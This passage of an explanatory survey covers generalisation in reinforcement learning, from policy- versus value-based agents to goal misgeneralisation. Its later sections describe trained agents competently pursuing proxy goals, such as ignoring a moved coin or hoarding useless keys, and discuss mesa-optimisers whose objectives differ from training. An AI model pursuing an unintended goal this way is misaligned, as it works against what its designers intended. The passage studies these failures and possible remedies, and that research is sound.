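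PPG, an earlier method, also separates the two networks but periodically trains the policy network to predict values. PPG scored 145 in training, higher than DAAC, but its 152 on new levels was lower than DAAC's score. When Raileanu and Fergus made DAAC's policy network predict values instead of advantages, its test scores also fell in the four games they tried. They acknowledge having no firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages helps.

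A Q-learner cannot separate the two tasks in this way, because it acts on its value estimates, so errors in those estimates can change what it does. In the short Ninja level, one step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the agent's path, which lowers its return by about 0.16. Mistaking the short level for the long one changes the estimates by about 1.8. This mistake is harmless if it lowers the estimates for all actions equally, but if the errors for two actions differ by more than 0.16, the agent may go the wrong way.

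When Liu and colleagues gave information about the level to the critic but not to the actor during training, the actor did better on unseen levels. This result is compatible with those of Raileanu and Fergus, because accurate values help to train a policy as long as the policy does not come to depend on the details needed to predict those values.

### What bootstrapping fits first

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) attributes part of the problem to bootstrapping. Suppose all of an agent's value estimates are too low by 1. With a discount of 0.9, the targets are too low by 0.9, so the agent detects an error of only 0.1. If the estimates instead alternate between 1 too high and 1 too low from each state to the next, a state whose estimate is 1 too high has a target that is 0.9 too low, so the agent detects an error of 1.9.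 It therefore corrects the alternating errors 19 times as fast as the shared one.

More generally, Lyle and colleagues show that for a table of values, a pattern of errors shrinks over time t in proportion to

exp(−t(1 − γλ))

Here λ describes how the pattern changes from one state to the next. It is 1 for a constant error and −1 for an error that changes sign at every step. An agent that instead learned from complete returns would reduce all patterns at the same rate, exp(−t).

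Bootstrapping makes a network fit abrupt differences between neighbouring states before it has learned the broad trend. Lyle and colleagues argue that this pushes the network towards treating each state separately, as a table does. To measure the effect, they updated a network on one state at a time and recorded how its outputs changed for the others. Their "update rank" roughly counts the independent patterns in these changes. It is highest for a table, where each update changes a single entry, and low for a network that applies what it learns in one state to many others.

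In Atari games with frequent rewards, DQN's update rank rose during training until it was higher than that of an untrained network. In Procgen, a critic with its own network had a higher update rank than the actors in every game early in training, but some actors later surpassed it.

Because update rank does not measure skill, Lyle and colleagues also tested a remedy. They trained a fresh network to copy a finished agent, so the copy never had to fit the misleading early targets. Copies of PPO policies did clearly better than the originals on new levels in five Procgen games. However, the thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports that copying brought no significant improvement on tasks unlike the training environment.

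In a further experiment, Lyle and colleagues compared policies and values directly by making two kinds of copy of DQN agents trained on Atari games. One learned the original's action values, and the other learned only which action the original chose. Noise added to the images changed the chosen action less often in both copies than in the original, and least often in the copy that had learned only the choices. Both copies learned from the same agent's recorded experience, so exploration cannot explain the difference between them. But adding noise to a familiar game is a much smaller change than introducing a new level.

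### Exploring more than the training levels require

Jiang and colleagues showed that an agent can fail in new situations even without a neural network. They trained tabular Q-learners in a 5-by-5 grid, where the agent always started in one corner and had to reach an adjacent corner. In the test, it started in a third corner, with the same goal and grid.

One learner explored in the usual way, by sometimes acting at random. The other added a bonus to actions it had rarely tried, choosing the action with the highest value of

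Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a))

where t is the number of steps so far, N is the number of times it has taken action a in state s, and c sets the size of the bonus. Both learners found the best route from the training start. From the new start, the learner with the bonus reliably found the best route, while the other did much worse and its results varied widely from run to run.

A policy-based agent would do no better than a value-based one in places it had rarely visited, because its action preferences there would also be nearly untrained. Exploration therefore explains a difference between the two kinds of agent only if value-based agents explore less. They often do, because DQN takes few random actions late in training, whereas PPO samples actions from its policy and often receives an entropy bonus.

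An agent that simply sought out uncertain outcomes would do badly in Procgen. It often cannot tell how long the current level is, so its predictions would stay uncertain however much it learned. Jiang and colleagues' agent, EDE, separates this uncertainty from uncertainty caused by a lack of experience. Several parts of its network each predict a range of possible returns for every action. If they all predict a return of either 2 or 4, more experience will not reduce the uncertainty. If one predicts 2 or 4 and another predicts 4 or 6, their disagreement suggests that the agent has not tried the action enough. EDE gives actions a bonus based on this disagreement.

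On new Procgen levels, EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the best earlier value-based agent. Its mean score was close to that of IDAAC, a slightly improved version of DAAC. Two methods that used all uncertainty to guide exploration did worse than ordinary DQN.

Jiang and colleagues also changed only how Rainbow explores in Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode. Rainbow's score rose from 4.3% to 11.7%, compared with 4.6% for PPO. Because Crafter keeps generating new worlds during training, this result shows better learning across many worlds rather than a smaller gap between performance on training and test levels.

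These results suggest that much of the older difference between the families came from how researchers made value-based agents explore. But exploration was not the only cause, because value-based agents remained far behind in the Procgen games Chaser, Maze, Heist and Miner.

### Complicated values and simple policies

Value-based agents may also be at a disadvantage because values can be harder to represent than good behaviour. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves this for a class of problems in which the agent works through a logic circuit and receives a reward of 1 only if the circuit's output is 1. The agent can easily find the next gate to evaluate, but to predict its return it has to know the output of the whole circuit. The paper proves that computing the best value is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a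 computer can solve in polynomial time. Computer scientists generally believe that networks with a fixed number of layers and a manageable number of units cannot solve such problems.

*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) is sometimes cited for the same point, but its main theorem concerns environments with simple dynamics in which both the optimal value function and the optimal policy are complicated.

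In one example, the state is a number between 0 and 1. Each step doubles it and removes the whole-number part, and one of the two actions also adds a tiny amount. The reward is about 1 whenever the state is at least one half, which means the first digit after the point is 1 in binary. Doubling shifts every binary digit one place to the left. The agent can mainly affect a digit that will reach first place about H steps later, where H = 1/(1 − γ), and the best action depends on digit H + 1 of the current state.

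Three straight lines are enough to describe the dynamics for each action. The best policy, however, has 2^(H+1) intervals, or 2,048 at a discount of 0.9, and changes from each interval to the next. The best value function is a fractal, which no finite number of straight lines can reproduce exactly. The number of pieces a policy needs to earn even 92% of the best return grows exponentially with H. The theorem is therefore an argument for planning with a model over storing either a policy or values.

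Dong and colleagues also generated environments at random. In one of them, the best policy had 765 pieces and the best Q-function had about 40,000, so the Q-function was more complicated than the policy. DQN did not find a near-optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden units, but planning three steps ahead with a learned model was enough to correct this. In realistic simulated robot tasks, however, they found no case where the best Q-function was too complicated for a sufficiently large network to represent.

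The optimal state-value function, V∗, can be simpler to represent than the optimal policy. For example, an environment might have 1,000 doors, each with its own keypad of ten buttons. The correct button gives a reward of 1, and any other button ends the episode with no reward. The optimal value of every state is 1, so a single number represents V∗, but a policy has to specify the correct button for each door. An agent that knew only V∗ would still need a model of the environment to find the correct button.

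Q∗ cannot be simpler than the policy in this sense, because the agent can find the correct button by comparing Q∗'s values. Dong and colleagues note that with two actions, a policy derived from Q in their one-dimensional setting has at most about twice as many pieces as Q. But an agent can act well on inexact values if they rank its options correctly (as described in the section on learning methods). A value-based agent therefore doesn't have to learn anything more complex than the exact values, and what it has to learn may be much simpler.

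### Overestimated actions and familiar actions

A value-based agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, but that estimate may be highest only because of an error. Suppose a frozen agent in a new level has five possible actions. One is familiar, and the agent correctly estimates its value as 2. The other four are unfamiliar. Each is worth 1, but the agent's estimate is equally likely to be 1.5 too high or 1.5 too low, so it is either 2.5 or −0.5.

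The agent makes the right choice only if all four errors are downwards, which happens with probability 1/16. In the other 94% of cases, the estimated return of the action it chooses is 2.5, but the actual return is 1. With only one unfamiliar action, it would choose wrongly half the time. The estimates are correct on average, but taking the maximum selects the ones that are too high. The example assumes independent errors. An error that raised all five estimates equally would not change the agent's choice.

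An agent that was still learning would correct such an estimate after acting on it, but a frozen agent repeats the mistake. During training, bootstrapping can also spread such errors to the estimates for earlier steps. For example, if this state's value is estimated at 2.5 when the correct value is 2, then with a discount of 0.9, a step leading to it would have a target of 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 instead of 1.8.

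Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, reduces this inflation by choosing the action with one set of estimates and evaluating it with another. In the example, if the second set is independent of the first, its estimate for a chosen unfamiliar action would on average be 1, the correct value. But the agent would still choose that action using the first set, so the method does not by itself protect a frozen agent.

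Agents that learn only from recorded data cannot, during training, test their estimates of how good each action is. In 2020, Aviral Kumar and colleagues addressed this with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimates for actions that the data do not support. The agent then prefers familiar actions, much as policy-based agents tend to.

Training makes a policy network more likely to take certain actions in the situations it encountered. In a new situation, it may repeat an action that worked in one with similar features. Because the network does not choose by comparing predicted returns, it avoids favouring actions whose returns are overestimated, but the familiar action may be wrong.

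In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train policies that race a drone through a series of gates. A policy trained on a single track in effect memorised one flight path. When the researchers added a gate along that path, the drone crashed, although the old path would have taken it through the new gate. On an unseen track, another drone turned right when it should not have.

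Policies trained on one track completed 0.0% of unseen tracks. A policy trained on a changing set of tracks completed 69.8% and flew only about 15% slower than policies trained specifically for each test track. When Green and colleagues placed the training gates at random instead of along smooth, flyable curves, a combined measure of success and speed fell by half. Adding memory did not help.

The experiment did not include a value-based agent, so it does not show which kind of failure is more common. The two kinds can also overlap, since a policy network may produce almost any output for an observation unlike its training data, and a Q-network can give familiar actions the highest values if its errors for the alternatives are small.

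### Whether the older ranking still holds

PPO's variants did better than value-based agents with standard exploration on Procgen, but EDE removed much of that advantage in 2023. In 2024 Matteo Gallici and colleagues introduced PQN, a simplified form of Q-learning that trains in many copies of the environment at once, without a replay memory or target network. They reported that it was competitive with a version of PPO with memory in Craftax, a faster and more complex successor to Crafter. This is further evidence against a general advantage for policy-based methods, although Craftax also generates new worlds throughout training.

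The 2025 and 2026 experiments described here mostly compare policy-based agents with one another. Green and colleagues varied the training tracks, and Liu and colleagues varied the critic. Ståhlberg and colleagues studied planning problems in which the available actions change with the objects, so their actor evaluates possible next states instead of outputting actions. They attribute most of the remaining failures to limits of their network design and to the conflict between solving every problem and finding the shortest solution, rather than to the learning algorithm.

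None of these results restores or reverses the older ranking. Designers of agents for new levels have better evidence for varying the training levels, improving exploration and keeping level-specific details out of the policy than for preferring either policy-based or value-based methods.

### What robust agents must have learned

An agent may do well in new levels because they resemble the old ones. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that does well under a much wider range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. More precisely, someone who knew how the agent would act under every shift could work out which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities.

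A simple example shows how. A reward lies behind one of two doors, and an observer wants to find the probability p that it is on the left. Consider shifts that put the reward on the left with probability q and otherwise leave its position to chance as before. The best choice is the left door whenever

q + (1 − q)p > 1/2

If the agent chooses the right door when q is below 0.2 and the left door when q is above 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.5 at the switching point, so p is 0.375. The observer has therefore found p, a probability in the environment, from the agent's choices alone. Similar tests could show whether a sign beside the doors affects the reward's position or only tends to match it. If the sign does not affect the reward's position, a robust agent should stop following the sign when someone sets it by hand.

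The theorem requires strong assumptions. The agent must come close to the best possible return under a very large set of shifts, including mixtures like those in the example, and must be able to choose its policy using a description of each shift. The theorem also assumes that no single policy is best under all the shifts, and that the agent's decision affects the reward only directly, not through other variables that determine it. This excludes tasks such as the corridor, where each step changes the agent's position. If the agent performs slightly below the best possible level, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate.

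In a 2025 sequel, *General Agents Contain World Models*, Richens, Everitt and two colleagues extended the idea to tasks with many steps. They considered agents that are given a goal as input and can achieve a wide range of them, including long sequences of smaller goals. An observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, and the estimates become more accurate as the agent handles longer goals. This result assumes that the agent observes the full state, that the dynamics do not change, and that every state is reachable from every other. An agent that is competent only at single-step goals need not contain such a model.

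Neither theorem depends on how the agent learned, so a policy or a Q-function that takes goals as input could meet the conditions. The agent also does not need a separate part that predicts the next state, since this information may be spread throughout its parameters. The theorems do not cover a typical Procgen agent, because it receives no description of the shift or choice of goals, and new levels from one generator are far from a complete range of changes to the environment.

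Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, also obtain a result that does not depend on the learning method. They analyse a version of the children's game "hot and cold" on an endless grid, where the agent observes only whether its last step took it closer to the goal. The agent trains within three steps of the goal and then has to find it from much further away. If the agent treated every history of moves and observations as different, it would have no experience of the longer searches. But eight internal states, one for each direction of movement, are enough to find the goal efficiently from any distance.

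Mustakim and Lehnert prove a limit on how much return an agent can lose on the larger task, and show how using fewer internal states can reduce that loss if those states still capture the distinctions the task requires. Whether the agent stored action probabilities or action values for the eight states, it would generalise to longer searches because it had learned which differences between situations it could ignore.

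## Why a competent agent can pursue an unintended goal

The agent that plays "hot and cold" succeeds because it ignores irrelevant differences, but an agent can also learn to ignore something important. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to fetch a coin that was at the end of the level, so it could earn the full reward without learning to look for the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent usually still ran to the end of the level.

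The argument that this can happen to competent agents in general has four premises:

1. Reward constrains an agent's behaviour only in the situations it meets in training.
2. Several goals fit the behaviour that earns high reward in those situations.
3. The learner's biases, such as which features its network picks up most easily, select one of these goals.
4. The agent's skills can carry over to a new situation even if the intended goal does not.

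Suppose a sign beside each exit of the corridor shows the reward there. The rewards vary from episode to episode, but the left one is always at least twice as large, so going left is always best. "Go left" and "go to the exit with the larger number" earn the same reward throughout training. An agent can learn "go left" without reading the signs, so it will probably learn that. If we later swap the rewards and the signs, an agent that learned "go left" will walk straight to the smaller reward.

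The argument supports only the conclusion that a competent agent can acquire an unintended goal. Researchers need experiments to find out how often this happens, and they must first define what counts as a case.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward but their formula from the first section classifies its path as goal-directed. They tested this in a small grid where each candidate reward function paid 1 for reaching one square. When the goal moved and a policy walked to the goal's old position, the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that the policy was goal-directed. For a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was 0.07.

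The researchers could therefore use the definition to distinguish the two kinds of failure in the grid, but only because they could list every possible goal. They acknowledge that in a large environment, a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

Shah and colleagues' definition depends on what the agent does and what a little tuning could make it do, so it also covers systems that did not learn by reinforcement. For example, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about expressions with two unknown variables, in which the model asked for each value before answering. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It could do the sum, but its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question first.

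The two definitions can lead to different classifications of the same behaviour. Suppose someone puts the coin on a ledge that the agent can reach only with a kind of jump it never needed in training, and the agent runs past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent heads efficiently for the wrong place. Shah and colleagues would count it as a capability failure if the agent would need to learn the jump almost from scratch. Their definition better fits the idea of a misdirected skill, but it depends on how much tuning counts as "a little", and they set no threshold.

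Neither definition requires the agent to represent a goal internally, so a case that meets either one does not show that the agent plans or wants anything.

### Situations that are missing or rare in training

A state the agent never visits contributes nothing to the policy gradient. Training still affects behaviour there, because a network uses the same weights in every state, but no reward corrects that behaviour if it is wrong.

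In the coin experiment, Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for getting the coin, which ends the episode. In the test, the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach. The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and ran to the end, and doing it in more levels reduced this further.

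An agent can also pick up the coin by accident on its way to the end, so the share of coins it collects is a poor measure of its goal. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected 59.13% of the coins, while a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right collected 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding hazards. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

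Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in Maze, another Procgen game, where a mouse looks for cheese. They trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around that corner. The corner no longer predicted the reward exactly, but agents still relied on it unless the region was quite large.

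Even careful training can produce these failures, because a designer may not know which feature an agent will mistake for the goal. Procgen was designed to give agents varied levels, but varying the obstacles and layouts did not help as long as the coin stayed in the same place. Moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to mostly fix the failure in CoinRun, but the researchers knew to do this because they had created the ambiguity themselves.

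Another objection is that an agent should learn the intended goal if its experience contains enough information to identify it. Shah and colleagues tested such a case in Monster Gridworld. The agent earns 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which give no reward. If a monster collides with an agent that has a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

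Shah and colleagues trained an agent in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and then tested it in episodes of 200 steps. Trained agents had often destroyed all the monsters by about step 25, but this agent kept collecting shields that were now useless, and it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained in 200-step episodes. During training it had been rewarded for apples and never for shields, so it had evidence about which of the two mattered. However, an agent that always preferred shields would also have done well in 25-step episodes, so there was little pressure to learn the difference.

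The effect was only partial, since the agent still ate some apples after the monsters had gone. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps, which did include periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained in episodes of 200. The premise about reward should therefore cover situations that are rare in training as well as those absent from it. If a mistake reduces average reward only slightly during training, the agent may never learn to avoid it.

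### Goals that fit the same behaviour

Two reward functions can lead to the same best policy in one environment and to different ones in another, as in the earlier example of the corridor with a left-hand reward of 4 or 5. Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralisation can arise from this kind of ambiguity. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguished it from harmless kinds, such as doubling all rewards.

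The alternative goal can also be a step towards the intended one. In Keys and Chests, an agent explores a maze and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Opening a chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key it found was useful. They then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the delay reduced its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

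Any behaviour is optimal under some reward function, so a sceptic could argue that attributing goals to an agent explains nothing. For example, a reward for doing exactly what the agent did would make even random stumbling optimal. Both definitions try to exclude such trivial goals. Langosco and colleagues compare the goal-directed explanation with the explanation that the agent follows a fixed rule, and Shah and colleagues look for a non-trivial task that the agent performs nearly perfectly. Several serious candidates may still remain. In CoinRun, the agent could have been heading for the right or for the wall at the end, and the researchers needed a further experiment, with a wall the agent could walk through, to tell which.

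The designer's intended goal may also be unclear. In a second version of Maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Going to the gem is an error only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects, and the training reward was the same for both goals.

This ambiguity also makes it wrong to describe the agent's new goal in these experiments as "unrelated to its original purpose" during training. Reaching the end of a CoinRun level always meant reaching the coin, and the agent needed keys to open chests. An agent whose goal had no connection with reward would have earned little, and training would have changed it. These goals are proxies, which accompany reward in training and separate from it afterwards. A designer can therefore look for features that accompany reward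 in training and test what the agent does without them. Once the proxy separates from reward, though, pursuing it may contribute nothing to the original purpose or even work against it.

### What the learner's biases select

If several goals earn the same reward, something other than reward must determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they depend on simpler features or because the agent achieves them more often. In Keys and Chests, the agent needs a key to open a chest, and chests were plentiful during training, so collecting keys was a good proxy for opening chests and gave more frequent feedback.

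*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 blog post, suggests that training favours simple goals. In its example, a network has three parameters. The networks that achieve a goal form a surface in parameter space if the goal requires a particular value for one parameter, and a line if it requires particular values for two. A learning algorithm that stops at the first good solution is more likely to reach the surface. The post calls this a guess, and its application to CoinRun is debatable. The post compares "go to the end" with "pick up the coin and go to the end", but the intended goal was just "pick up the coin", which is not obviously more complicated than "go to the end". A reader of the post replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than their simplicity.

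In the Maze test with the gem and the line, the agent went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to get there. This looks like a bias towards colour over shape. However, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the images. When the game shrank them to the size the agent receives, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. The gem and the original line were also slightly different shades of yellow.

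They redrew the objects in pure colours, used small mazes without dead ends, and trained over 1,000 agents. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many preferred the line and others the gem. Retraining with another seed on the same task could therefore change the agent's apparent preference from colour to shape.

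This happens mainly because the agents receive images as separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line appears in both of those grids. An agent that learned to find the line in the green grid alone cannot distinguish a yellow line from a green one, so it chooses the green line. An agent that used the red grid barely detects the green line and goes to the gem. The apparent general preference for colour or shape was therefore largely an arbitrary choice between the two grids.

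Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this on plain black backgrounds by measuring whether an agent's choice between a green line and a red line predicted its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The first choice accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in the second, so other factors must also have contributed. In another experiment, with 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A designer who tested only a few training runs would probably have missed this behaviour.

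These results support the premise that something other than reward determines which goal an agent pursues. The goal also seems to depend partly on chance, so designers would find it harder to predict than if biases always led to the same one.

### Goals from earlier training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether an agent's training history predicts its later preferences. They used PPO to train 298 agents in 8-by-8 mazes, some in one stage and others in two. In each stage, an agent earned a reward for reaching one kind of object, such as a red cross. The second stage rewarded either the same object or a different one. For 190 agents, another object that gave no reward was also present during at least part of training.

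Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used every pair from a set of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that had never been goals, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. Most of these choices had no counterpart in training, so the agents could have chosen inconsistently.

To measure consistency, they gave each object a score for each agent and predicted its choices with the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)):

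P(A rather than B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, A's score is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's. A's score must then be 2 higher than C's, so the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's comparisons. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining comparisons. The agents' preferences were therefore largely coherent, even though training had not required this.

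Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. For example, an agent that had learned to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. If both goals shared a feature, such as red, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature. The agent also learned less about the new feature, because the old one already led it to the goal.

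On average, shape affected the agents' preferences more than colour did, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. The two experiments used different networks and images, so neither result establishes a general rule. Black had the weakest effect of all the colours and shapes used as goals, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by ten numbers, w, instead of the 4.8 million parameters of its network. An object's features, φ, are a list of ones and zeros for its colour and shape. The model gives the object the value

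v = φ · Sw

where S is a table that describes how strongly each feature affects learning and how far learning about one feature carries over to another. If only this object is present, the agent reaches it with probability σ(v).

The model then simulates training. It changes w to increase the probability of reaching the goal, plus an entropy bonus with weight τ. The gradient is

(1 − τv) σ(v) (1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ

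It always points along Sᵀφ, a direction that depends only on the goal's features, and it becomes zero when v reaches 1/τ. All the values of w for which v = 1/τ form a flat surface, or hyperplane. Training moves w along a straight line at right angles to this surface until it gets there. Mathematicians call this a projection. If training starts from w₀, it ends at

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

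The fraction is the goal's remaining shortfall in value divided by the squared length of Sᵀφ.

Suppose all features have equal strength and do not affect each other, so that S drops out of the formula. Let τ be 0.5, which makes the target value 2, and start every feature at 0. Training on a blue diamond raises blue and diamond to 1 each. A red cross still has a value of 0, so training on it next raises red and cross to 1 each. Blue and diamond stay at 1 because nothing in this second stage penalises them, so the agent keeps its old preferences.

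The table compares this with a first goal that shares a feature with the second.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

After training on a red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 1 because it is red. Training adds the remaining 1 by raising the values of red and cross by 0.5 each, so red ends up at 1.5 and cross at 0.5. Reversing the order of the goals swaps the values for diamond and cross, so two agents trained on the same set of goals can have different preferences.

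When features differ in strength, training divides the value between them unequally. If S doubles the effect of shape relative to colour, one stage of training on a red cross gives 0.4 to red and 1.6 to cross. The agent would then prefer a blue cross to a red diamond, although it has never had to choose between colour and shape.

Brown and Young fitted a model with 57 parameters, shared by all the agents, and compared its predictions with the agents' choices. They measured the error with the KL divergence, which is zero for perfect predictions.

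| Model | Error when fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents when fitted to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Using only the last stage of training made the predictions much worse, so earlier training clearly matters. The order of the stages mattered less than the example might suggest. The model's predictions could also be more accurate, because scores fitted separately to each agent's own choices had an error of only 0.092.

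These results support the idea that the order of learning might matter more than simplicity, though only for the order of training stages, not for the order of learning within one stage. They come from PPO agents with one kind of network, and Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed. The results with the yellow gem are a reason to test how much each agent's preferences change with the seed. The experiment also does not show whether a Q-learner would keep its early preferences in the same way.

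### Skills that carry over

An agent's skills can generalise when its goal does not, even though both come from the same training. CoinRun suggests that this is because training rewards the skills more often than it separates the intended goal from other goals. An agent has to jump over obstacles in every level, whether it is looking for the coin or for the end of the level, so training constantly rewards good jumping. Training favours looking for the coin over running to the end only in levels where the two are in different places. If these make up 2% of the training levels, the agent can practise jumping in fifty times as many levels as those that separate the two goals.

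The premise requires only that the agent's behaviour stay competent, and the agents in CoinRun and Maze show that it can. This answers the objection that a policy network has no separate parts for skills and goals, so we have no reason to expect one to survive without the other. A planner with separate models of dynamics and reward does have such parts, but in a policy network the distinction may exist only in how we describe its behaviour.

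An agent does not always stay competent when its environment changes. Langosco and colleagues consider varied training necessary for goal misgeneralisation, because an agent trained in a narrow environment may memorise a sequence of actions. Some of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to find a yellow line lost much of their skill when they had to choose between a blue line and a yellow gem. A change of environment can damage both an agent's skills and its goal, which results in a capability failure.

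An agent that gets stuck usually does limited harm. Retained skills can make the outcome worse, because they let an agent heading for the wrong place reach bad states that an incompetent agent would never reach. The sphere-visiting agent reached such states when it followed a misleading partner.

### The analogy with evolution

Long before these experiments, researchers made a similar argument from human evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, but people generally care more about things such as food and love than about how many descendants they have. In the past, pursuing these things helped people have children who survived. Now that people can eat too much rich food or use contraception, pursuing them may no longer increase reproductive success.

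In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto studied why evolution might favour such substitutes. In one of their simulations, an agent could eat only when it was not thirsty. They measured its success only by how much of the time it was not hungry, then searched for the reward function that made a learning agent most successful. The best one also rewarded the agent for not being thirsty. Langosco and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent with limited experience or computing power often does better on the true measure if it trains on a proxy.

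In that simulation, however, the proxy was part of the reward function. An agent that sought water was doing what its reward encouraged, whereas the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level even though only the coin gave a reward. The simulation therefore explains why a designer might choose a substitute reward, or evolution might produce one, but not why an agent with a correct reward would learn the wrong goal.

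In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues used the analogy to raise a more specific concern. They argued that training might produce a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, much as evolution produced human brains, and that this objective could differ from the one used in training. They called such a system a mesa-optimiser. Langosco and colleagues treat goal misgeneralisation as a separate phenomenon. An agent can misgeneralise without any internal search, and their experiments do not show that the agents search.

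Critics, including Quintin Pope in a 2022 essay, object that the analogy compares the wrong processes. Evolution selects genes, which influence how a brain learns but do not specify what each person will come to value, whereas reinforcement learning directly adjusts the parameters that produce an agent's behaviour. On this view, training is more like a person learning within one lifetime from the brain's own reward signals, and evolution is more like a designer choosing the reward function. Ackley and Littman's simulated world had this structure, since evolution shaped the agents' evaluations and learning shaped what they did.

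This is a good objection to using evolution to predict how likely a trained agent is to acquire an unintended goal. It is weaker against the modest claim that success in one environment need not mean success in another. The CoinRun and Maze experiments support that claim directly, so the argument about artificial agents does not depend on the analogy with evolution.

### Training where the agent falls furthest short

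If an agent learns an unintended goal because situations that distinguish it from the intended goal are too rare in training, a training method could look for those situations and use them more often. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose choosing training levels by the agent's regret. Regret is the highest expected return of any policy in a level minus the expected return of the agent's policy in that level.

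A level is called distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy loses more than C under the true goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A share α of levels is distinguishing during training, and a larger share β is distinguishing afterwards.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return over a fixed set of levels. Suppose all returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is at most ε, training could stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after training and loses more than βC under the true goal.

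For example, let α and ε both be 0.01. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in 99% of the training levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best. If every level after training is distinguishing and C is 0.5, the same policy loses more than 0.5 on average. The theorem proves only that training could produce such a policy. It does not establish how likely this is, because it includes no assumptions about the learner's biases.

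The second theorem is about training that minimises the largest regret an adversary can cause by choosing the levels. If the agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average return will be within ε of the best possible after any change in how often the levels occur. In the example, an adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, where the proxy-pursuing policy's regret is more than 0.5, so training could not stop at that policy.

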